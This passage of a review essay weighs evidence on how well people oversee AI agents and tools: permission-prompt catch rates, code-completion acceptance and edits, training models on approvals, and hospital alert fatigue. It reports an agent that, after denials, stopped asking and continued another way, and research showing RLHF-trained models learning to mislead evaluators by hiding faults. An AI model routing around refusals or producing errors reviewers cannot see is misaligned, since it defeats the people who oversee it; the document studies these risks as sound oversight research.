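| With exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| With instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consent ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

People caught 45% of unsafe actions with the first screen and 76% with the last. Nearly three quarters of the improvement came from adding facts. The last step, from the log to the ledger, only rearranged those facts, and its effect on unsafe approvals is uncertain. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Decisions were about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log.

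When the danger depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers did no better with the ledger than with the log, approving 7 of 30 requests in both cases. One sentence may be too short to explain a long chain. Hossain and colleagues also assumed that the sentence was always correct. They point out that a confident but wrong summary could cause the automation bias it is supposed to prevent, and they have not yet tested whether people would notice the error.

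Reviewers took twice as long with the ledger as with the short description, and they approved slightly fewer sound requests. That drop looks small in the table because half the requests were malicious. If only 10 of 1,000 requests were bad, and the approval rates for sound and bad requests stayed the same, reviewers using the ledger would stop about three more bad actions than those using the short description, but would also refuse about 58 more sound ones. That may be worthwhile for payments, but probably not for file searches.

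### Why the catch rates differ so much

These studies were not designed for comparison with one another, and they differ in nearly every respect that could affect the result.

| | Anthropic | Yan, group approving each action | Hossain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad requests | 1 per session | 7 of 18 | 6 of 12 |
| What people saw | A command | A plain-language description | One of four screens |
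| Participants | 1,053 professional testers | 34 people outside the software industry | 80 unpaid volunteers |
| Their job | Coding, with prompts along the way | Supervising an assistant | Judging requests |
| Catch rate | 13.6% | 59.6% | 45% to 76% |

People miss rare targets more often, so the share of requests that are bad may explain some of the variation in how often people block them, but not all of it. Once bad requests are common, making them more common doesn't seem to help. In Yan's second group, the model removed eight harmless actions, so seven of the ten prompts people saw were for overreach. They still blocked overreach slightly less often than people who saw seven in eighteen.

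Repetition can't explain the gap either, because Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of bad actions even early in a session. The biggest difference may be what people thought their task was. In the two smaller studies, participants only had to judge the agent's actions. The testers had coding to do, and the prompts interrupted it. In Skitka's flight simulator, a second task similarly drew attention away from the gauges. Like the testers, most people who use agents at work have other work to do while they review prompts.

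People's decisions also depend on what they see, as the four screens showed. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents that destroyed, leaked or otherwise mishandled files, or could have done so, for *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. In 31 of them, an uninformative prompt was part of the cause. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show the code in that file, which the command runs. In 80 reports, the user had let actions run without review. People tend to report dramatic failures, so these numbers don't show how common each problem is.

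The testers did not have a high catch rate despite their professional experience, but they may have had a reason to hurry, and the study did not compare them with beginners. Other evidence suggests that technical skill can make people less cautious. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) found that people who used Linux or test versions of web browsers, both rough signs of technical skill, ignored several kinds of security warning more often than other users.

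None of the participants had anything of their own at risk. Akhawe and Felt review earlier experiments that show how much this can matter. In one from 2007, people logged into a bank's website and saw a warning that the connection might not be safe. Overall, 53% continued, but only 36% of those who used their own bank passwords instead of fake ones did. In another study, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to ignore the warning, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

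So developers would probably stop a dangerous command in their own code more often than 13.6% of the time. By the same reasoning, people would be more careful with their own money and messages than the two smaller studies found. Having nothing at stake therefore can't explain why the testers did so much worse than the others.

### What practitioners say about their own habits

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher.

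Some interviewees explained why. One said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." This person had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another complained of having to click something every ten seconds, which defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time.

In the survey, 76.6% of practitioners said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they did not expect. If they do, they could be reviewing risky requests carefully even though they approve most requests overall. But a person has to read a request to know that it is risky, and 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

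The interviews also give reason to doubt software that learns from past answers. Some agents offer to remember an approval, and researchers have proposed systems that predict what a user will allow from what she allowed before. Salerno and colleagues argue that users may approve repeatedly because they are tired or facing a deadline. A system trained on those approvals would keep allowing actions that the user approved only for those reasons.

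Refusing an action doesn't always stop it, either. One interviewee refused several requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. After a while the agent stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limits. A denial blocks only one action, though the user may have meant to rule out the whole approach. So the share of bad actions that people refuse is only an upper limit on the share of harm they prevent at the prompt.

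### Older evidence from pilots, phones and browsers

Airline pilots also approve bad actions, even though they are trained to supervise automation and have their own lives at stake. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents in which the automation acted only after the pilot agreed. In each descent, either air traffic control gave inconsistent instructions or the automation was about to carry out instructions wrongly. Pilots often failed to notice the problem, especially under time pressure, and let the action go ahead. They were worst at noticing errors in how the automation carried out an instruction, especially when it did more than they expected.

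That last kind of error closely resembles overreach by an AI agent. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001), a review, explains why such errors are hard to see. Pilots of highly automated aircraft no longer scan all their instruments. They check particular ones to confirm that the system is doing what they expect, and an unexpected action may not appear on any of those. For example, some flight computers delete the altitude limits for the descent when a pilot selects a different runway, and pilots often miss this because they have no reason to look for it.

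The consultant from the first section might review her email the same way. She expects it to go to the client, finds the client's two addresses in the list, and approves. To catch the competitor's address, she would have to look for something she had not thought of. She needs to see the full list, but that may not be enough. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar numbers.

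Early versions of Android showed a list of permissions when someone installed an app, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues studied whether people paid attention to these screens. According to slides by a co-author, Egelman (2012), 17% of the people in the laboratory looked at the permissions while installing an app, and 42% did not know that permissions existed.

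Early research on browser warnings was just as discouraging. Akhawe and Felt describe a 2006 study in which 15 of 22 people quickly dismissed a warning about a website's security certificate without reading it. Only one of the 22 could later describe its contents. By the time Akhawe and Felt began their work, many security experts had concluded that it was futile to rely on users for such decisions.

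In their field data, however, users continued past only 7% to 23% of warnings about malicious software or phishing (fake sites that steal passwords), depending on the browser and the type of warning. The data covered more than 25 million warnings in 2013 and came from people who had agreed to share it with the makers of Firefox and Chrome.

Browsers also show a warning, called an SSL warning, when they can't confirm that they have a secure connection to the right website. Firefox users continued past 33.0% of these warnings, and Chrome users past 70.2%. Firefox required three clicks to continue and Chrome only one, but Akhawe and Felt doubt that this explains the difference, because an extra click made no visible difference for the other warnings. They suggest that Chrome users may have grown tired of the warning, because Chrome repeated it on every visit, while Firefox remembered when a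 user had decided to trust a site. They also suggest that Chrome's rate was higher because it blocked some important sites outright instead of letting users decide, which removed cases where people would have been careful. Google later redesigned the warning with visual cues that favoured the safe choice, and the share of people who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

This is the best evidence that a better prompt can change what people do, but the browser warnings that worked had advantages that most agent prompts lack. Nearly every warning about malicious software or phishing was correct, whereas most agent prompts, like many hospital alerts, concern things that are fine. The warnings also filled the page and urged people to leave, while a typical agent prompt presents approval and denial as equally reasonable. People who turn back from a suspicious website usually lose little, but people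 who deny an agent's request delay work they asked for.

An agent could work more like the browser by interrupting only when something looked wrong. The model in Yan's second group partly did this, asking people to approve every case of overreach but only three of the eleven necessary actions. But the prompts described each action neutrally, without warning that it went beyond the task, and people approved 46% of the overreach.

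## What do code-completion studies show about accepting and editing?

The prompts in the last section let people approve or deny an agent's proposal but not edit it. Programmers have had a widely used editable design since 2021, when GitHub released Copilot. At first, Copilot only did inline completion, suggesting code at the cursor while the programmer typed.

When the programmer pauses, the software sends some of the surrounding code to a language model and shows the model's continuation in grey. If she presses Tab, the grey text is added to the file, and she can change or delete it like anything she typed herself. If she types something else, it disappears.

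Code completion differs from an approve-or-deny prompt in two ways besides letting the programmer edit. Refusing takes no effort, because she only has to keep typing, and accepting is not final, because the code does nothing until she runs it. Programmers accept roughly 30% of completions, while Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Programmers ignore most completions because they wanted to write something else, so the lower rate doesn't show that they judge completions more strictly.

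### What happens after the Tab key

Acceptance rates have changed little over the years. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) found in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* that Copilot's users accepted 27% of the suggestions they saw in early 2022. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) gives a rate of about 30% for a tool from JetBrains, a programming software company. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) reports that developers at the company ZoomInfo accepted about a third of Copilot's suggestions.

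These rates don't show what people do with a suggestion once they have it. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, recorded this for 55 students in a first-year Java course, who used a completion tool that offered one line at a time. On average, students accepted and kept 18.4 suggestions, accepted and immediately edited 17.7, accepted and immediately deleted 0.6, and ignored 36.3. They inserted about half of the suggestions with the Tab key but kept about a quarter unchanged, and either figure could be reported as an acceptance rate. Students varied widely, and ten never kept a suggestion they had inserted with Tab.

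Professionals also change much of what they accept. Ziegler and colleagues, who worked at GitHub, checked accepted suggestions at four points in time and counted a suggestion as mostly unchanged if its edit distance was below 33%. Edit distance is the number of characters someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another, measured here as a share of the text's length.

| Time since acceptance | Completely unchanged | Mostly unchanged |
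|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 64% | 86% |
| 2 minutes | 56% | 80% |
| 5 minutes | 51% | 77% |
| 10 minutes | 46% | 76% |

After ten minutes, programmers had changed more than half of the suggestions they had accepted, and heavily rewritten or deleted about a quarter. So people do edit when editing is easy and part of the job. But the figures don't show how many of the changes fixed an error. A programmer might instead have renamed a variable or used the suggestion as a template for something different.

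### Accepting first and checking later

*Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) examined what programmers were thinking at each moment as they used Copilot. Twenty-one people at a large company spent up to about 20 minutes on a coding task with it. Immediately afterwards, they watched a recording of their screen and labelled each segment with what they had been doing, such as writing new code or checking a suggestion.

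Checking suggestions took 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity, while writing new code took 14%. All activities that existed only because of Copilot, including waiting for suggestions and wording requests, together took about half of the session.

The participants sometimes accepted a suggestion before checking it properly, intending to do so later. Some wanted to see the code in colour, because programming software colours code in the file but shows suggestions in plain grey. Others wanted to see what came next, because Copilot often suggested code line by line and one line might only make sense after the next. The participants later edited 53% of the suggestions they accepted this way, compared with 18% of those they had checked first.

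Participants who postponed checking a suggestion did check it later at least some of the time, and in 53% of cases they did so immediately after accepting it. Software that records only the time between display and acceptance misses most of this checking. For postponed suggestions, that time averaged 3.25 seconds, but the average rose to 15.21 seconds when Mozannar and colleagues included the later checking.

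This habit is fairly safe in a code editor because the programmer can still correct the text before running it. Evidence from code completion therefore applies best to designs that separate accepting a suggestion from releasing it.

How carefully programmers check also depends on whether they already know what they want. In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 programmers use Copilot, interviewed them, and distinguished two modes of use. In acceleration, the programmer knows what to write and uses Copilot to type it faster. In exploration, she doesn't know how to proceed and uses Copilot to find out.

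In acceleration, the programmers compared each suggestion with the code they had in mind. They looked for a few expected features, such as the name of a function or the shape of a loop, and quickly rejected anything that didn't match. They rarely accepted a suggestion that needed repair unless the repair was obvious. One programmer accepted a call to a function named "handshake", checked whether the function existed, and corrected the name without losing his train of thought.

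When exploring, the participants had nothing to compare the suggestion with, so they read it line by line, ran it or looked up the documentation. They were much more willing to accept code and edit it. One programmer accepted a 40-line block, saying, "It's close enough to what I want that I can modify it." In total, the participants spent about 249 minutes exploring with Copilot and 105 minutes accelerating.

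Checking more carefully did not always help. One participant accepted code that opened a file for reading only, so the program failed when it tried to write to the file. The participant never found the cause and spent a long time adding code to fix an unrelated step. Another said that errors in generated code were harder to see than those in his own. When Copilot showed several alternatives, some programmers assumed that the first was best and only skimmed the rest, an example of anchoring.

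These results fit the idea that editing helps mainly with faults that are easy to see and repair. People edit more in unfamiliar work, but they also have more trouble finding faults there.

### Do people who edit write safer code?

Security flaws are a good test of this because code can work and still be insecure. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, five programming tasks involving security and randomly assigned 33 of them to use an AI assistant. The assistant was in a separate panel rather than offering inline completions, and participants could edit any code they copied from it.

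The group with the AI assistant gave fewer secure answers on four of the five tasks. In a task about signing a message so that the recipient can confirm who sent it, 3% of the AI group wrote a secure solution, compared with 21% of the others. In a task about adding an entry to a database, 36% of the AI group left a flaw that would let an attacker insert commands, compared with 7% of the others. The difference across all tasks, adjusted for experience, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

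The AI group was nevertheless more confident, on average, that its answers were secure. Within that group, participants with insecure answers trusted the assistant more than those with secure ones.

People who engaged more with the assistant tended to write more secure answers. Most of the secure answers (87%) differed substantially from anything the assistant had produced. On an encryption task, 20% of answers were insecure among people who had adjusted the assistant's temperature (how varied its output is), compared with 70% among those who hadn't. People with security experience copied less of the assistant's output on most tasks.

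None of this shows that editing made the code secure, because Perry and colleagues randomly assigned access to the assistant but not the amount of editing. The comparison also counts an answer as heavily edited if the participant ignored the assistant and wrote all the code alone. Some insecure answers also differed substantially from the assistant's output, so people can edit a lot and still leave the flaw in.

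Another early experiment, by Sandoval and colleagues, found only 10% more security bugs in C code written with AI suggestions, according to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024). This roughly agrees with the results of Perry and colleagues, whose one C task was also the only task where the assistant didn't seem to make security worse. All of these experiments used models from 2022 or earlier. Current models make different mistakes, and probably far fewer in short tasks like these, but the gap between programmers' confidence and their code's security depends on the programmers too and may change more slowly.

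### Experienced developers and larger suggestions

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied 16 developers who maintained large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. These developers had more reason to care about the result than students solving set tasks. They listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent.

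The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20%.

The developers accepted less than 44% of what Cursor generated. In a survey, 75% said they read every line of AI-generated code, 56% said they often had to make major changes to it, and all said they modified it at least sometimes. In the recordings that the researchers labelled, reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9% of the time on tasks where AI was allowed.

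This trial is some of the best evidence that people can supervise editable output seriously. The developers knew the code, would have to maintain it, and usually had a colleague review it before it was merged. The quality of the submitted code looked similar with and without AI. But the researchers did not plant errors, so the trial doesn't measure what share of errors the developers caught. The claim that they read every line also relies on their own reports, and they misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points.

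The slowdown finding is out of date. In a follow-up, METR (2026) collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, starting in August 2025. Ten developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less. METR considers both figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had kept certain tasks out of the study. The results don't show whether developers saved time because newer models needed less correction or because they checked the output less.

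The way developers check suggestions appears to have changed. In *Programming by Chat*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,579 chat sessions that 899 developers had with Cursor and Copilot. These developers described what they wanted and let the assistant change several files, rather than accepting one line at a time. They often asked the assistant to check its own work by reviewing or running the code. The developers in the sample had all published their chat histories, and about two thirds of the projects had only one contributor, which means many of them had no colleague to catch what they missed.

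Developers in these sessions can still edit every line, but it is harder to compare changes across five files with what they had in mind than to compare a single line. As suggestions get larger, the developer's decision gets closer to approving or rejecting the whole.

### Why acceptance rate says little about oversight

Companies that make completion tools track acceptance rates because they are easy to record and have some connection with how users feel. Ziegler and colleagues matched 2,047 survey responses with usage data and found that, of all the measures they tried, acceptance rate correlated best with how productive people felt. But the correlation was only 0.24, so acceptance rate accounts for about 6% of the variation in how productive people felt.

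The share of accepted suggestions that remained unchanged after ten minutes had no correlation with perceived productivity. This surprised the researchers, who explained that a suggestion can be a useful starting point even if the programmer rewrites it. A company that wants satisfied users therefore has a reason to prefer the acceptance rate as a metric. For oversight, the finding means that people's satisfaction is a poor measure of how much correction the output needed.

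Acceptance also depends on who is choosing and when. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that developers who had accepted many suggestions before accounted for a disproportionate share of acceptances. In the Copilot data, American users accepted 21.2% of suggestions during working hours and 23.5% at weekends. The suggestions were probably no more correct at weekends, but users who were mainly active then accepted more on any day, perhaps because it is easier to suggest code for personal projects.

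The acceptance rate is also easy to inflate. Ziegler and colleagues point out that a company could cut each suggestion in half and show the parts one after the other. This would turn one acceptance into two and add hardly any rejections, with no benefit to users. The researchers advise against using the rate as the only criterion of quality.

The acceptance rate rises both when suggestions get better and when people become less careful, so it can't be used as a catch rate, and neither can the approval rate for Claude Code's prompts. Even when programmers review a suggestion carefully before accepting it, their acceptance doesn't show that they could explain the code later.

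One alternative to the acceptance rate is survival, or how much accepted text remains after a certain time. Mozannar and colleagues recommend it because people accept some suggestions before checking them, which inflates the acceptance rate. Survival over ten minutes reflects the checks they make afterward, and survival over months can also reflect errors that appear only when people use the software.

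Long-term survival of code is hard to interpret, and earlier studies contradicted each other. One found that human code lasted longer than code from every agent it examined. Another found similar rates of change, though agents' code needed more fixes. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 854,139 lines that human developers and AI agents had added to 215 projects. It analysed the same lines in 88 ways, varying choices such as whether to count lines or whole contributions.

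Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, generally lasted longer than human code whichever method the researchers used. For Devin, an agent that works autonomously, the result depended on the method. When the researchers treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses comparing code across projects showed that developers changed Devin's code sooner than human code. That number fell to 3, no more than chance would produce, when the researchers accounted for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together.

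Even a reliable measure of how much code survives doesn't establish that the code is correct. A faulty line can survive because nobody reads or uses it, and developers may delete a sound one when the project changes direction. Knowing why people changed a line helps, but the answer also depends on how the reasons are classified. When keyword rules were used, developers appeared to change Devin's code for different reasons than human code. This difference did not appear when language models classified the changes, and their classifications agreed much better with human judgment.

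Edit distance measures how much a person changed but not whether the change mattered. If a programmer needs to count upwards and the tool suggests "count--", which counts downwards, she can fix it by replacing two characters with "++". Renaming a variable throughout the same function takes many more edits and may fix nothing. Similarly, the consultant can prevent a serious leak by deleting one address, or spend ten minutes polishing the greeting.

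Studies that plant errors come closest to measuring oversight directly, because the researcher knows which suggestions are wrong. Hutchison and colleagues planted suggestions that contradicted what the student was trying to do, including the "count--" example. Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with Tab and left them unchanged were misled by more of the planted ones (correlation 0.73).

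Part of that correlation follows from the definitions. A student failed a check by accepting the planted suggestion without immediately changing it, so anyone who accepts everything fails every check. A student who accepted the suggestion and repaired it a minute later would also fail. A better test would check whether the error remained when the student ran or submitted the code. Failing the checks correlated only weakly with students' results on the task (−0.17), perhaps because they could still find the errors when they ran their programs.

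### What a yes, a no and an edit teach a model

People's answers can also train the model that made the suggestions, so the choice of interface affects what future suggestions look like. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, as much as a coin toss. It carries less if people nearly always give the same answer. If a is the acceptance rate, the average information per answer is

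H = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂ (1 − a)

An answer carries 0.88 bits of information on average at an acceptance rate of 30%, but only 0.19 bits at the 97% approval rate of Claude Code's prompts, because a yes is easy to predict.

A no is more surprising but doesn't show what was wrong, whereas an edit does, as when the consultant deletes the third address. An edit also gives the developer a rejected text and a preferred one, so they can train the model to make the preferred text more likely and the rejected one less likely. But the edit doesn't show why she made it, so the model might learn that she avoids this competitor or that she likes short lists of recipients.

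*Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) found in pilot tests that people who rejected a suggestion within 0.3 seconds hadn't considered it. A developer who trains a model on every rejection would mistake these rejections for criticism of the suggestions.

Despite these limits, yes-or-no signals work well for some purposes, partly because there are so many of them. Cursor uses them to train Tab, the model behind its inline suggestions, which handles hundreds of millions of requests a day. The company described the method in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025). In its simplified example, the model gets a reward of 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model suggests nothing. If the user would accept with probability p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

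0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best if it makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Users mainly saw fewer suggestions they didn't want. A yes or no is enough to teach a model when not to make a suggestion, but this reward doesn't depend on whether the accepted code is correct.

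Learning from edits takes more work. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) proposed a way for writing assistants to do this without retraining. After a user revises a draft, a language model compares the two versions and describes what the user seems to prefer, such as short sentences or a formal tone. The system stores this description along with the type of document. For the next draft, it looks up descriptions from similar documents and adds them to its instructions. This reduced the amount of editing in tests on summaries and emails, though another language model simulated the users. One advantage is that a person can read and correct the stored descriptions.

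Edits are expensive, because somebody has to read each draft before deciding whether to change it. Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, studied how to choose which of a model's answers to send to an editor, who can be a person or a stronger AI system. If the editor changes the answer, the result is new corrective data. If the editor merely confirms it, the model learns little that it didn't already know. They proved that the best rule is to send an answer z when

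η(z) > α + βc(z)

Here η(z) is the probability that the editor would change the answer, and c(z) is the cost of checking it. α sets how selective the system should be, and β reflects how tight the budget is. For example, a long mathematical argument needs a higher probability of change than a short factual answer to be worth checking. Since the true probabilities are unknown, the software estimates them from the answers it has already sent. On four sets of test questions, it missed fewer useful corrections than a language model that picked the answers directly.

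The theory treats whatever the editor returns as the validated answer, but people are less reliable than that. In the invented example from the second section, 50 of the 1,000 proposals were faulty. The reviewer noticed 30 of these and also edited 95 of the 950 sound ones, so only 30 of her 125 edits (24%) responded to a real fault. A model trained on her edits would mostly learn her taste, and it would also learn that the 20 faults she missed were fine.

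### The risk of learning to look right

If a model is rewarded when people accept its output, it can increase its reward either by making fewer errors or by making errors that people don't notice.

In an invented example of how this could go wrong, a reviewer sees 100 suggestions and rejects every one with a visible fault, but can't detect hidden faults. Training then replaces 30 of the visibly faulty suggestions with 15 sound ones and 15 that have hidden faults.

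| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions | 40 | 55 |
| Visible faults | 40 | 10 |
| Hidden faults | 20 | 35 |
| Suggestions accepted | 60 | 90 |
| Faulty suggestions among those accepted | 20 (33%) | 35 (39%) |
| Catch rate | 67% | 22% |

The acceptance rate rises from 60% to 90%. The model has improved and now produces 45 faulty suggestions instead of 60, but more faults get through. The reviewer's catch rate falls by two thirds, although she is as careful as before.

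Wen, Zhong and colleagues observed something similar in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained language models with a standard method that rewards answers people are likely to approve of, then gave human evaluators a few minutes to judge each answer. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but it raised the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers as correct, by 24% for questions about a text and by 18% for programming problems. After training, faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests that evaluators wrote themselves.

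Training on edits doesn't remove this risk. Reviewers don't edit faults they miss, so a model trained to minimise edits gets the same reward for hiding a fault as for avoiding it. Edits do help with the faults reviewers notice, since they show the model the right answer and not only that something was wrong.

To counter the risk, developers need evidence that doesn't depend on the reviewer's impression when accepting an output. For code, they can run tests that the model hasn't seen, or check whether someone later had to fix the accepted lines. Before and after training, they can also give reviewers a sample of outputs that experts have already checked for faults. If the acceptance rate rises while reviewers catch a smaller share of the known faults, the model's persuasiveness has grown faster than its accuracy. When an email goes to the wrong recipient, the only later evidence may be a complaint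 from the client, if there is any evidence at all.

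## What do hospital alerts show about yes-or-no warnings?

Hospitals have used yes-or-no prompts for much longer than the makers of AI agents have. When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, software checks the order against the patient's record and a database of drug risks. If it finds a possible problem, such as an overdose, an allergy or a dangerous combination of drugs, it interrupts her with a warning. She can then cancel the order or override the warning, which means placing the order anyway, often after giving a reason.

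### How often do clinicians override alerts?

Van der Sijs (2009), in *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, recalls that doctors at a Dutch university hospital complained about useless alerts and admitted that they often overrode them without reading. Her review of the early research, first published in 2006, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. In one hospital, they overrode 90% of all alerts but only 27% of warnings about serious overdoses.

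Newer reviews give similar figures for alerts about drug interactions. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 studies and found that doctors overrode 90% of these alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) covered 44 studies and found an average override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Hospitals differ too much for either average to be a good guide to any one of them.

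*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports 4.4 million alerts in two Saudi hospitals, where clinicians overrode 95% of them. Every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients produced 323 alerts.

### When is an override the right decision?

Many alerts are wrong or irrelevant, so a high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians are careless. In two of the early studies that van der Sijs reviewed, more than a third of alerts were false alarms. In one of them, expert reviewers agreed with 95.6% of the decisions to override a valid alert. A doctor may override a drug-interaction alert, for example, knowing that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years or that the alternative is worse.

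Other studies are less reassuring. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant warnings, where clinicians accepted 40% of 24,849 interaction alerts. Reviewers checked 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and judged 68.2% appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. Across the studies O'Sullivan and colleagues collected, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

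The override rate alone is a poor measure of how often clinicians heed correct alerts. In an invented example, clinicians at one hospital accept 40 of every 100 alerts and override 60, 20 of them by mistake. Clinicians at another accept 10 of every 100 and override 90, 5 of them by mistake. If every accepted alert is correct, clinicians at both hospitals heed two thirds of the correct alerts (40 of 60 and 10 of 15), despite override rates of 60% and 90%.

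Researchers often use the override rate to measure alert fatigue, the tendency to dismiss alerts because there are too many or because most are irrelevant. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one defined how to tell whether alert fatigue was present, and only three reported how often overrides were inappropriate. They recommend looking instead for a lasting drop in appropriate responses from an established baseline. The same test would suit prompts from AI agents, but somebody would have to judge which answers were appropriate.

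The reasons clinicians give for overriding alerts are of limited help with that. In the Saudi hospitals, 37.7% of overrides had no recorded reason. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that common reasons such as "Will monitor" revealed little about alert fatigue. If the consultant's email program required a reason for every approval, its records would probably fill with similar phrases.

### Why do clinicians stop responding?

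Alert fatigue may come from habituation, or from clinicians receiving so many uninformative alerts that they struggle to pick out the useful ones.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years, these clinicians received 326,000 drug alerts and about 1.3 million reminders, such as those for vaccines and screening tests.

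Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients they saw made no difference. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so that rate had little room to fall.

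The evidence for habituation was weaker. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of six newly introduced reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and the fall may have occurred because many patients have already had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. But six reminders is a small sample, and these clinicians were already used to thousands of others. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

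*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* shows the importance of new information more clearly. The alerts warned that a patient's genes affected how the body breaks down certain common painkillers. Clinicians accepted 63% of 2,361 alerts, with no clear change over five years. They accepted 40% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and, by subtraction, about 96% when the patient had not. Many clinicians may have reasoned that a drug the patient had already tolerated was safe, though past tolerance doesn't rule out later harm.

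If the main problem is repeated prompts that tell users nothing new, changing the colour or wording of an agent's prompts will do little. Asking less often about actions the user has already considered should help more, provided the agent still asks when an action involves a new recipient or file.

### What happens when an alert is hard to dismiss?

Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tried making an alert much harder to override. The alert covered the blood thinner warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which raise the risk of bleeding when taken together. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, this "nearly hard stop" blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

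The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to this alert or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. After 57.2% of the new alerts, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% in the control group.

The university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because four patients in the group with the new alert had waited too long for a drug they needed. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, but none of the four was harmed. The board had originally rejected the study because it considered the new alert so obviously better that denying it to the control group seemed unethical.

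Four delays among 194 alerts is a small number, and the trial doesn't show how many bleeds the alert prevented. Its main measure counted an alert as a success whenever the clinician didn't repeat the order, even if the patient needed the drug. A high refusal rate at an agent's prompt can mislead in the same way. If the consultant had to fill in a form to approve every email, she would probably send fewer mistaken messages, but some clients would wait days for their reports.

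### What happens when the software is wrong?

Clinicians can trust alerts too much, although the more common complaint is that they override them. Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed the research on automation bias in 2012 and estimated that wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. In a later experiment, they found that some family doctors who had chosen the right drug switched to a wrong one after seeing incorrect advice.

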